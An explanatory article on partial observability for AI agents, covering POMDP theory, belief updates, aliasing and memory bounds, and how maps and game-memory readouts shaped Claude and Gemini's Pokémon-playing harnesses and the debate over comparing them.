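# Partial observability in AI agents: what can and cannot be inferred from frames and maps

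## What does it mean for part of an agent's world to be hidden?

An agent faces partial observability when it has to act without seeing everything that determines the results of its actions. Card players, robots in buildings, and AI systems that operate a computer through its screen all face it. The mathematics for it came from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected that work to AI, in terms that papers on language-model agents still use.

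*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that play Pokémon Red and Emerald, role-playing games in which the player explores towns and caves, talks to characters and fights turn-based battles. At each step the agent receives a frame, which is a rendered picture of the game, and a text map of the visible tiles, in which a full stop marks walkable ground, a hash sign marks a wall and an N marks a non-player character (one that the game controls). The agent responds by pressing buttons. The map doesn't include a walkthrough, a list of objectives or route-finding. The paper calls the environment partially observable because the agent can see the intent of non-player characters and the mechanics of battles only as far as the frame and map show them.

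### State, observation, history and harness

The state of an environment is everything about it that determines what will happen after each possible action. In Pokémon, the state includes the player's position and numbers in the game's memory that never appear while the player is walking, such as the step counter for Repel, an item that keeps weaker wild Pokémon away for 100 steps. If someone knew the full state, knowing the past as well would not improve their forecast, because the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and the action. This is called the Markov property.

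An observation is what the agent receives at one step, which here is the frame and the map. The history is the sequence of past observations and actions. Hidden state is the part of the environment's state that the current observation does not show.

A fact is always hidden from a particular agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise treats a variable as "latent" for a given agent at a given time, and better tools may make it observable later. The Pokémon text map is such a tool. Karten and colleagues' software derives it from the memory of the emulator (the program that runs the old game on a modern computer), and it covers the screen plus a small margin of tiles beyond it. The agent can read a wall in that margin off the map, even though the frame doesn't show it. Without the map, the wall would be hidden from the agent, although nothing in the game would have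 changed.

The harness is the software around a model that determines what it receives, what it may do and what it remembers. Karten and colleagues divide it into a system prompt (the standing instructions), sub-agents for particular jobs such as battles, skills (reusable routines such as a path-finding program) and a memory. Their minimal version supplies only frames, the map, the buttons and a generic prompt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from an evaluation harness, the infrastructure that runs and grades tests, and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together. A report that a model failed to notice something is therefore incomplete unless it describes the harness.

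### The standard model

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, puts these ideas into a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩:

- S is the set of states the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- T is the transition function: T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.
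- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O is the observation function: O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o once action a has led to state s′.

S, A, T and R alone form an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the current state. Ω and O add an imperfect sensor between the agent and the state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same tuple for language-model agents, whose actions are mostly text and whose observations may be web pages or program output. It adds a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less.

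An agent in a POMDP must choose its actions without knowing the state. Kaelbling and colleagues find it unpromising to rely on the latest observation alone, because a robot in an office building would then do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. To do better, the agent needs to use its history.

### Belief and the tiger problem

A history grows with every step, and much of it is irrelevant to the next decision. A belief condenses it into a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given the history. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

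b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s predicts the probability of each new state s′ from the old probabilities and the possible effects of the action. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states that make the actual observation likely. Dividing by the overall probability of that observation makes the new probabilities add up to one.

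Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate belief with the "tiger" problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

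Suppose the agent has no idea where the tiger is, so its belief in "left" is 0.5. It then hears the tiger on the left. The weight for "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the weight for "right" is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing 0.425 by the total of 0.5 gives a new belief of 0.85. A second report of "left" gives weights of 0.7225 and 0.0225, which raise the belief to about 0.97.

| Reports heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average reward for opening the right-hand door |
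|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, left, right | 0.85 | −6.5 |

One report of "left" already makes left the more likely answer, and a second doesn't change that guess. But the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is negative after one report and positive after two. An agent that stored only the most probable state couldn't distinguish these situations. Kaelbling and colleagues compute that the best policy for an agent that starts out uncertain and keeps playing indefinitely is to listen until one side has two more reports than the other. If listening were right only 65% of the time, the agent would need a lead of five.

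In the last row of the table, a contradictory report cancels one of the earlier ones, so the belief is the same as after a single "left" report. The two histories differ, but they call for the same action. In general, a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail about the past would improve the agent's knowledge of the current state or its expected reward.

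Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing until a door opens. Another example from the same paper shows the prediction step changing the agent's belief. Four squares stand in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent is equally likely to be on any of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west; a wall at either end stops it. If it still does not see the goal, its belief for the first, second and fourth squares becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has received the same uninformative picture twice, but it is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end because it knows what it tried to do. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, admit that they mistakenly left the prediction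 step out of an earlier version of their algorithm, and warn that omitting it gives wrong beliefs whenever actions can change the state.

Chattopadhayay and Halder note that exact planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of steps (at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory) and undecidable for an unlimited number, so practical methods approximate. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reworks the tiger problem using a collection of sampled guesses instead of an exact distribution. About half of the guesses place the tiger on the left at first, and roughly 85% do after one growl from the left.

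### Five kinds of hidden state

In the tiger problem, only the tiger's location is hidden. The agent already knows how the doors work, what it stands to win and how reliable its hearing is, and the Bayes update needs all of that as input. An agent in an unfamiliar game may know none of it. An unknown rule can still be treated as a part of the state that stays fixed, and a belief can range over candidate rules as it ranges over doors. But the number of candidate rules may be enormous, and nobody has listed them in advance. Sorting hidden state into five kinds is useful because an agent looks for each kind differently.

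Places out of view are the most familiar hidden part of an agent's world. The *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes a Pokémon Blue agent whose map hides each coordinate until the agent has seen it. The harness then stores the tile automatically. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes an equivalent on websites, where an agent has to scroll and click to reach closed dropdown menus and other content outside the current view.

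Counters and modes are quantities and settings that change what an action does without appearing on the screen. The Repel counter is one example. In Pokémon Crystal, the switch positions in the Goldenrod Underground are a mode, because they control which shutters are open and therefore whether the agent can walk down a corridor. Karten and colleagues ran an agent that wrote itself a truth table to keep track of the switches and shutters.

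Rules govern how the environment responds, for example how much damage an attack does. Unlike a counter, a rule normally stays the same for the whole game, so an agent that has learned it can keep using it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, depends heavily on hidden rules. Karten, in a separate post also titled *Continual Harness*, says it pushes agents to model the mechanics and revise that model as evidence comes in.

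Goals can be hidden even when the rest of the environment is visible. *NeSyFS* (2026) models language-model agents that carry out users' requests, and assumes that neither the state nor the reward function is directly observable while the agent works. Such an agent may read every page correctly and still misjudge what would count as success. Li and colleagues make a milder assumption by including past rewards in the agent's history. An agent that sees its score after each action can test a guess about the goal, while one that gets no score until the end has to rely on the wording of the request and its prior knowledge.

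The last kind consists of other players' private information and plans. In the hidden-role game studied in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), some players are secretly werewolves. The software gives each player the public events and that player's own private ones, but withholds the list of roles. Only the seer, who can check other players, learns the results of those checks. Plans are harder to determine than roles. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes games in which the hidden fact is an opponent's fixed strategy, a set of probabilities for choosing each move, which the agent has to estimate from the moves themselves. The "intent" of a non-player character in Pokémon does not belong in this category, because the game's code moves these characters using rules and counters.

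### What the history settles, what an experiment reveals, and what stays hidden

A fact may be missing from the current frame even though the agent's history determines it. Suppose the agent used a Repel and has since walked 40 steps. No frame shows that 60 steps remain, but an agent that knows a Repel lasts 100 steps and has kept a record of its steps can calculate this. The record must include the relevant moment, though. Karten and colleagues report that one of their agents spent days on the Goldenrod puzzle because it had skipped the post-battle dialogue that contained the hint.

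Other facts are missing from the history because the agent has never taken the action that would reveal them. The Olivine Lighthouse in Pokémon Crystal has pits in its floor, and an agent that has always walked around them cannot learn from its record what happens when it steps in. An agent running on Gemini 3 Pro eventually found out by stepping in, and cleared the tower. Such experiments usually carry some penalty. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a grid game in which the agent sees a 5 × 5 window of a 9 × 9 board and can take a MEASURE action, which uses energy to reveal nearby hidden cells. A POMDP treats these actions like any others. In the tiger problem, listening has a reward of −1 and returns an informative observation.

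Some facts stay hidden whatever experiment the agent runs. When an opponent folds in poker and the dealer shuffles the unseen cards back into the deck, nothing the agent can do in later hands depends on what those cards were. The opponent's betting is still evidence, so the agent can reasonably assign a probability of 0.8 to the hand having been weak, but no further action will move that probability to 0 or 1. A hidden fact is identifiable if some sequence of actions and observations would settle it. The Repel count and the effect of the pits are identifiable, unlike the folded hand.

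An experiment can also destroy the information it was meant to obtain. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* restates Moore's theorem that in some machines, any two states can be told apart by some experiment, yet no single experiment can determine which state the machine started in. For example, suppose a machine has three states that look alike, A, B and C, a fourth state D that lights a lamp, and two buttons. The red button takes A and C to D, and B to A. The blue button takes A and B to C, and C to D. If the machine starts in A and the agent presses red, the lamp lights, which rules out B. But A and C both lead to D, so nothing the agent does afterwards can tell them apart. If the agent presses blue first instead, the lamp stays off, which rules out C, but A and B both lead to C and can no longer be told apart.

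The difficulty disappears if the agent can reload a saved copy of the starting state. It presses red, reloads, presses blue, and infers from the two results together that the machine was in A. Emulators can save and reload games this way, so whether a fact is identifiable may depend on whether the harness lets the agent use that function. Karten and colleagues designed Continual Harness to work within one continuous run, without resets.

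## What can one frame settle, and what needs the history?

A frame settles a fact if the fact holds in every state that could have produced that frame. When a Pokémon frame shows a wall to the player's left, the agent can be sure the wall is there, because the game would have drawn open ground differently. The agent can't tell from the same frame how many Repel steps remain, because the game draws the same picture with 60 steps left as with 6. Researchers call it aliasing when two different states produce the same observation. Reading the frame more carefully doesn't help with an aliased fact, so the agent needs its history or a new experiment.

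### Identical pictures, different futures

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) illustrates aliasing with a toy level in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The level is larger than the screen, and the camera scrolls as the player looks for a goal cell. The screen shows the same grid at two camera positions, but pressing "right" leads to different next grids because different parts of the level lie beyond the edge.

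Suppose a corridor has ten cells in a row with the goal in the tenth, and the screen shows only the agent's cell and its two neighbors. In both cell 4 and cell 8, the agent sees itself with empty floor on either side. A step to the right from cell 4 leaves the picture unchanged, but the same step from cell 8 brings the goal into view. The agent can't tell from the current frame which of the two cells it is in, but it can if it started at the left-hand wall and counted its steps.

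The corridor is deterministic, and so are the games in ARC-AGI-3. Each state and action lead to exactly one next state, which the benchmark's quality checks confirm by replaying recorded wins and losses. But a picture shows only part of the state. An agent that sees the same action lead to two different results from the same picture might conclude that the game is random, when it has in fact confused two states. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore models ARC-AGI-3 as a deterministic POMDP.

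In a deterministic game, an agent that knows the rules and the starting state can also calculate the present state from its own actions, without looking at the screen again. The agents in *Tycho* and *MEMENTO 3* do this by writing a program that imitates the game. The program builds a state from the first frame of a level, then updates it using the recorded actions. A program that built a new state from each frame could not distinguish moments that look the same but have different hidden states.

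### What a memory has to keep apart

Lehmann and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much of the past an agent has to keep. Two histories are distinguishable if some sequence of actions, legal after both, would lead to different results, such as a different picture, cost or outcome. A memory is sufficient if its contents, together with the actions still to come, determine all of those results. The bound, their Proposition 1, is that a sufficient memory must have different contents after any two distinguishable histories.

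A sufficient memory must have different contents after two distinguishable histories. Suppose the contents were the same. The contents and the future actions determine the results, so every sequence of actions would give the same results after both histories. This is a contradiction, because two histories are distinguishable only if some sequence of actions gives different results after them.

The current frame is a very short memory, so by the proposition it is insufficient whenever two distinguishable histories end in the same frame. This can happen if the game has a switch it doesn't draw, a timer, an item in an inventory or a structure off the screen. The proposition also gives a minimum size for a sufficient memory. The Repel counter can hold any value from 0 to 100, and walking on would eventually distinguish any two values, so the counter alone requires at least 101 different memory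 contents, which takes seven bits. A sharper picture can't supply this information if no pixel depends on the counter.

In a game with chance, the same reasoning applies to the probabilities of results. In the tiger problem, the probability that the next report will be "left" is 0.745 after one report of "left" and 0.83 after two. A memory that supports correct predictions must therefore distinguish the two histories, as the agent's belief does.

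The agent doesn't have to store its entire history, though. One agent may walk straight to cell 8 of the corridor while another goes back and forth on the way. Any future action would have the same result after either history, so an agent that knows the corridor can store "cell 8" in both cases.

Lehmann and colleagues point out that interaction cannot distinguish internal workings that have the same consequences for every future sequence of actions. One version of Pokémon might count Repel steps down from 100 to 0, and another might count them up from 0 to 100. If everything the player can see and do is the same in both versions, the player cannot tell from any frame, record or experiment which one is running. This doesn't hurt an agent, because it would play both versions the same way.

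Two rules that have agreed so far may still be told apart later. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a game in which every wall seen so far stands in column 7. "A box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" then fit the whole history equally well. The first wall in another column could show which rule is correct, so the correct rule is identifiable even though the agent hasn't identified it yet.

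### A hidden budget behind a rounded bar

Some facts are neither fully visible nor fully hidden, because the screen shows them only coarsely. In tu93, one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, a bar of 64 cells shows how much of the player's move budget remains. If the budget is M moves, then after n moves the number of lit cells is

round(64 × (M − n) ÷ M), which is the same as round(64 − 64n ÷ M).

The game never displays M. At the start all 64 cells are lit whatever M is, so the first frame gives no information about it. After one move the bar shows 63 cells. The unrounded value, 64 − 64 ÷ M, must therefore lie between 62.5 and 63.5, which means that 64 ÷ M lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The whole numbers that satisfy this are 43 to 127. (A budget of 128 would give exactly 63.5, which rounds up to 64.)

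The second move is more informative. A budget of 86 to 127 would leave 63 cells lit, 52 to 85 would leave 62, and 43 to 51 would leave 61. If the bar shows 61, the agent can cut its list from 85 possible budgets to nine. Lehmann and colleagues stop there, but the same arithmetic works for later moves. Suppose the true budget is 50.

| Moves made | Lit cells | Budgets that fit this reading and the move count | Budgets that fit every reading so far |
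|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 43–127 | 43–127 |
| 2 | 61 | 37–51 | 43–51 |
| 3 | 60 | 43–54 | 43–51 |
| 4 | 59 | 47–56 | 47–51 |
| 5 | 58 | 50–58 | 50–51 |
| 6 | 56 | 46–51 | 50–51 |
| 7 | 55 | 48–52 | 50–51 |
| 8 | 54 | 49–53 | 50–51 |
| 9 | 52 | 47–50 | 50 |

The range of possible budgets shrinks unevenly. The third move rules out none of the nine that remain, because all of them would leave 60 cells lit. The fifth leaves only 50 and 51, which produce identical bars for the next three moves. The ninth rules out 51, which would have left 53 cells lit.

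The third column shows what the agent would know if it kept a move counter but forgot the earlier bars. After nine moves it would still have four candidates. The full record leaves only 50 because the bar showed 58 after the fifth move, which rules out 47, 48 and 49. Even an agent that remembered the move count and its four most recent frames could not choose between 49 and 50.

Larger budgets take more moves to identify because each move changes the bar by less. With a budget of 100, the agent needs 18 moves. In this range, the agent can always identify the budget by the time the bar runs out, but that may be too late to use it. An agent rarely needs the exact number, though. After the first reading, it can infer that it has at least 43 moves in total, which is plenty for a short route. In one of Lehmann and colleagues' runs, the agent's program made no predictions about the bar and still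 found a 13-move route that completed a level of tu93.

### From stacked frames to recurrent networks

Aliasing was a problem for game-playing neural networks long before ARC-AGI-3. The complete state of an Atari 2600 fits into 128 bytes of memory, but a player sees only the screen. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Deep Q-networks, which learned to play dozens of Atari games from pixels, took the last four frames as input because two or more positions of the ball reveal its speed and direction.

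Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, examined 49 of these games and found none that was still partially observable given four frames. For a harder test, they made the screen flicker by blanking the whole picture with probability 0.5 at each step. They replaced one layer of the network with a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The recurrent network received one frame at a time, while the network it was compared with received a stack of ten. The recurrent network was trained over ten steps at a time, so both networks could use the same amount of history.

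On flickering Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the recurrent network averaged 12.1 and the stacking network −9.9. But across ten flickering games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic advantage for recurrence, and the recurrent network did significantly worse on the shooting game Beam Rider. It did, however, lose less of its score when both networks were trained on normal games and then tested on flickering ones.

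Flickering tests memory only over short gaps. Ten blank screens in a row occur about once in a thousand tries, so a ten-frame stack nearly always contains something useful. The stack fails when something earlier still matters, because it treats any two histories with the same last ten frames as identical (Proposition 1). A recurrent network can in principle remember an earlier event for as long as necessary, but it has to learn which events to remember.

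The history also includes the agent's actions, which frames alone leave out. The agent in the row of four squares worked out its position from two identical pictures because it knew which way it had tried to move. In *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) paired each observation with an action before passing both to a recurrent network's memory. They tested the design on flickering Atari games, among others.

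Many agents in 2026 keep their history outside the neural network. Lehmann and colleagues describe one, PRO-LONG, that appends every observation, action and outcome to a single log, which the language model searches with ordinary programming tools. The agent in *MEMENTO 3* learned a model of Pong from its recorded play, and a controller based on that model won all three test games 21–0.

### Why a complete record is expensive to use

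A complete history contains everything the agent has learned from the environment, so no summary of it can be more informative. But deciding what to do after each possible history is difficult because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, a problem researchers call the curse of history. With five actions and ten observations, each step multiplies the number of histories by 50. After 20 steps there are about 10³⁴, too many to write down a separate instruction for each.

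A belief shortens the record to one probability per state. But if a planner divides the space of beliefs into small regions, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of states. This is manageable in the tiger problem, which has only two states.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in known methods. When the agent always sees the state, a computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. When the agent sees the state only partly, finding an optimal policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Even with unlimited computing beforehand, the agent most likely could not carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory while it acts.

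The same paper shows that if the agent receives no observations at all, the problem is NP-complete. Computer scientists believe this is easier than the problem with partial observations. A blind agent's plan is a list of actions, so a computer can quickly check how good a proposed plan is. Partial observations let an agent do better, but its plan must branch on everything it might see, which makes the best plan harder to find.

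Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, and that even finding the best policy of this limited type is NP-hard.

So far the agent has known the rules and has needed only computing time. An agent that doesn't know the rules must also take actions to learn them. The standard example is a combination lock. Each attempt consists of a fixed number of button presses. The lock starts in a "good" state, and one wrong press puts it in a "bad" state for the rest of the attempt. The two states look the same until the end, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if the lock is still in the good state and nothing otherwise.

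A lock with four buttons and a ten-press code has 1,048,576 possible codes. Each failed attempt rules out only one, so the agent can do no better than try them one after another. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2016) uses a lock of this kind to prove that the number of attempts an agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. But an agent that already knew the code could open the lock on its first attempt, and it could work out which state the lock was in from its own record of presses.

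Now suppose that a lamp goes out after the first wrong press. The agent can find the first correct button in at most four attempts, then the second, and so on, for a total of no more than 40. Without the lamp, the number of attempts grew exponentially because the screen didn't show which press was wrong.

### How revealing do observations have to be?

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the lock example into a condition: different mixtures of states, not just different individual states, must give different distributions of observations. Suppose the state consists of two lamps, each on or off, and at each step the agent sees one of them, chosen at random. Any two states differ in what the agent is likely to see. But an even mixture of "both on" and "both off" gives the same distribution of observations as an even mixture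 of the two states in which the lamps differ. If both lamps change at random between steps while a hidden rule keeps them either matched or opposite, the agent could watch forever without learning which rule applies.

Liu and colleagues therefore require that any two mixtures of states with no state in common produce different distributions of observations. They call a POMDP "weakly revealing" if this holds by at least some margin, α, which is formally a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the table of each observation's probability in each state. For an agent that hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time at every step, α is 0.7. It falls to 0.3 at 65% accuracy and to 0 at 50%, where the reports carry no information.

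Liu and colleagues' learning algorithm keeps every model of the environment that fits the record almost as well as the best one. It picks the model with the highest predicted reward, follows the best policy for that model, adds the result to the record and discards the models that no longer fit. If the agent earns the predicted reward, it is already doing well, and if it doesn't, it has learned that the model was wrong. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1 ÷ α, though the computing time can still be exponential.

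A single observation can meet this condition only if there are at least as many possible observations as states, and most games have far more states than observations. Liu and colleagues extend the condition to several consecutive steps. In the ten-cell corridor, cells 2 to 8 all look the same, but three steps to the left or three to the right would tell any two of them apart. The number of attempts needed may grow exponentially with the length of these runs, and they show that no algorithm can avoid this in general. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) uses a modified combination lock, which reveals its state only over two steps, to prove further lower bounds on the number of attempts.

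Golowich and colleagues ask when planning becomes easier for an agent that already knows the rules. Their condition, observability, requires that if two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict differ by at least a fraction γ of that amount. An agent certain the tiger is on the left expects 85% "left" reports, and an agent certain it is on the right expects 15%. The beliefs differ by 100 percentage points and the predictions by 70, so γ is 0.7.

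Under this condition, old information matters less over time. Suppose one agent starts with the correct belief and another assigns the same probability to each of the S states. Both then update on the same actions and observations. Golowich and colleagues prove that after t steps the expected difference between their beliefs is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × S. With two states, this bound drops below 0.01 after 20 steps if γ = 0.7, and after about 650 if γ = 0.3. A planner can therefore ignore everything before a recent window. This justifies stacking frames in theory, provided that the stack is long enough for the quality of the observations.

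The resulting algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

For the games in this field, a single case of aliasing, where two states share a picture, is enough to break the observability condition, however informative the rest of the game is. ARC-AGI-3 always draws the same picture for the same state, so an agent certain of one aliased state and an agent certain of the other predict exactly the same observation, which makes γ 0.

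*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition that tolerates aliasing. A POMDP is decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation is right with at least a fixed probability ρ, whatever the true state is. In the corridor, seven cells share a picture, so a random guess among them is right one time in seven. Over 30 steps, there is about a 99% chance that at least one such guess is right.

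The agent doesn't know which guess was right. If it did, it could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. Instead, for each recent step, the algorithm tracks the probability that the last correct guess was made there. The result is a compact approximation of the full belief, even when that belief depends on something that happened long ago. Planning again takes quasipolynomial time for any fixed ρ, but 1 ÷ ρ appears in the exponent, so the running time rises steeply as more states share a picture. The algorithm also needs a complete description of the game, including what every action does in every state.

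## What do maps and state readouts add?

Developers can give a Pokémon agent a map or a state readout, which is a set of values copied from the game's memory. Neither describes the game completely, but they can reveal part of the state that the frame hides. They can also present facts the frame already shows in a form the agent reads more reliably. Much of the measured benefit comes from this better format, although only new facts reduce how much of the state is hidden.

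### Three kinds of map

The most dependable map is one that software reads from the game's memory, like the text map that Karten and colleagues used. That map marks walls, open ground and characters, as well as ledges, signs and other usable objects, and it gives the player's position and direction. These entries are correct even when the model misreads the picture.

A memory map can also reveal things that a human player can't see. Rock Tunnel in Pokémon Red is a cave that stays dark until the player uses a move called Flash. A reader commenting on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an account of Claude's first completed run in May 2026, pointed out that Claude didn't need Flash because its harness highlighted the walkable tiles.

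A map of tiles leaves out anything the game doesn't visibly attach to a tile. Early in Pokémon Red, the player has to walk into the grass north of the first town to meet Professor Oak and start the story, but the map shows ordinary grass there. In Pokémon Blue, one character gives up a key only after the player has talked to him twice, but the map marks him with an N whatever his script requires. A map that labels every tile "passable" or "impassable" can't represent a ledge, because the player can jump down it but not climb back up. None of these maps show the rules of battle.

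A fog-of-war minimap, like the one in the Pokémon Blue harness, fills in as the agent explores. It holds little that the agent's full history doesn't, but it saves the agent from reconstructing a cave from thousands of old frames, and it shows where the unexplored areas begin. Its entries can go out of date. The switches in the Cinnabar Mansion open and close barriers, so a stored layout is correct only for the switch setting when it was recorded. Claude Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in that building without working out which switch did what. A full minimap also no longer shows the agent where to explore next. After first beating Pokémon Blue, Gemini kept playing and got lost in Mt. Moon, and one viewer suspected that it had no unexplored area left to head towards.

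The agent can also draw its own map and record things that the other maps omit, such as where a door leads or what a character said. But this map is only as accurate as the agent's vision and its sense of position, and the agent may keep trusting a mistake long after writing it down.

### What the 2025 harnesses showed their models

David Hershey of Anthropic ran Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream of Claude playing Pokémon Red. He also published a simplified version of the code, and qingze's *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* quotes its description of the loop. The program takes a screenshot, reads the game state from memory and sends both to Claude. Claude then chooses buttons to press or a tile to walk to. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey left much of the programming to Anthropic's coding agent, including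 the overlay of markings that the program draws on the screenshot.

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built a similar system for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pokémon Blue. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the project's own page, describes a loop that starts with the program taking a screenshot and reading status data from memory. The program draws a grid over the screenshot to help with spatial reasoning and sends everything to Gemini. Gemini either answers directly or calls a specialized agent, another instance of the model with instructions for finding paths or solving boulder puzzles. The program extracts a button from the answer, presses it, waits for the game to update and starts again.

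| What the model received | Claude, Pokémon Red | Gemini, Pokémon Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot with coordinates, impassable tiles in red and passable ones in cyan | Screenshot with a grid and more detailed text labels |
| Readout from memory | Game state, including the current location | Position, party of Pokémon, map details and on-screen text |
| Map beyond the screen | None | Text version of a fog-of-war minimap |
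| Help with routes | A program that walks to a chosen tile on the screen | A second Gemini that plans a path by reasoning |
| Regular criticism | "Critic Claude" | "Guidance Gemini", every 25 turns |

Zhang's harness copied the on-screen text from the game's memory because Gemini couldn't read it well enough. Breunig (2025), in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, quotes Google DeepMind as saying that the model "struggled to utilize the raw pixels" of the Game Boy screen, despite excellent scores on real-world vision tests.

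### The dispute over the minimap

By April 2025, Gemini had got almost twice as far in Pokémon as Claude, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Google employees promoted the result. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post from that month, argued that nobody could tell, because both models read the screen badly and Gemini had better labels and a minimap. The post rated Claude's route-finding program slightly better than Gemini's. A commenter disagreed because Claude's program reached only tiles on the screen, while Gemini's path-finding agent could plan a route halfway across an explored map.

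Zhang called the fairness of the minimap "subjective" but didn't consider it cheating. He argued that people build mental maps as they play, that language models couldn't yet do this by themselves, and that the minimap made up for it. He also asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, and when someone asked why Gemini was ahead, he credited the "better framework". Hershey, by contrast, said he had tried not to "hyper engineer" his harness, and thought it would be trivial to build a better program for beating the game with Claude in the loop. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* later called his stream the best test of the underlying model, because similar projects gave their models much more help.

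Zhang's comparison with human players covers only part of what his minimap did. Human players build a mental map from what they see, and they can misjudge a wall. The harness filled in the minimap from tile data, so it replaced perception as well as memory. That is reasonable in a project to test how far a model can get with good tools, but it weakens any conclusion about what the model can see.

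One remedy is to give every model the same readout, as *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) does for a race through the opening of Pokémon Emerald. Agents receive frames and the species, levels, health and status conditions of their own Pokémon. The interface withholds puzzle states, moving obstacles, items and the moves each Pokémon knows, so that perception remains difficult.

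### Labels that helped and maps that didn't

In April 2025, an anonymous programmer tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, starting from Hershey's public code. *Research Notes*, the programmer's report, describes models that could barely see. In the first room, they usually headed for the bed or a plant, said the stairs were there, and wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the actual stairs. Coloring impassable tiles red reduced such errors, but the models still sometimes tried to walk through the red tiles.

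The programmer then let the models write labels at map coordinates. The labels helped a little, such as in finding a building again, but a wrong one, such as "entrance" on bare ground, could mislead a model for hundreds of actions. Maps that the models drew in text characters were "a total loss", with inconsistent coordinates and wrong directions. The models also failed to produce a usable map when the programmer replaced the screenshot with correct wall data from the game's memory, so misreading the screenshot doesn't fully explain the failure.

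Labels written by software worked better. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* describes the next version, in which the harness printed "Impassable" or "Explored" directly on the tiles and "CHECK HERE" on every unexplored one. The "CHECK HERE" label helped, although a model could have worked out which tiles were unexplored from the other labels. The harness also supplied a text map that gave the number of moves to each tile, but the programmer found that a plain list of coordinates worked better still. A critic model had instructions to trust data from the game's memory, to be wary of the player model's labels, and to distrust its vision most of all. These findings are one person's impressions from a few runs, which cost about $30 per 2,000 steps, so they don't reliably measure how much each change helped.

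Newer models need less of this help. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 with a harness that no longer had its critic, its hints about the graphics or much of its general advice. Hershey had added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots. Zooming adds no information to the picture, though it often helps a model notice details. Opus 4.7 could see the floor switches in Victory Road without zooming, but the same switches had stopped Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A commenter who had watched the earlier runs thought both models had probably seen the switches and dismissed them as decoration, which would make the failure one of reasoning.

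Even a correct label doesn't help an agent that ignores it. Opus 4.5 needed a key card that lay on the floor of an office building, and the harness marked it with a small text label. The model had been treating items on the ground as worthless, and it took about 50,000 steps to get through the building.

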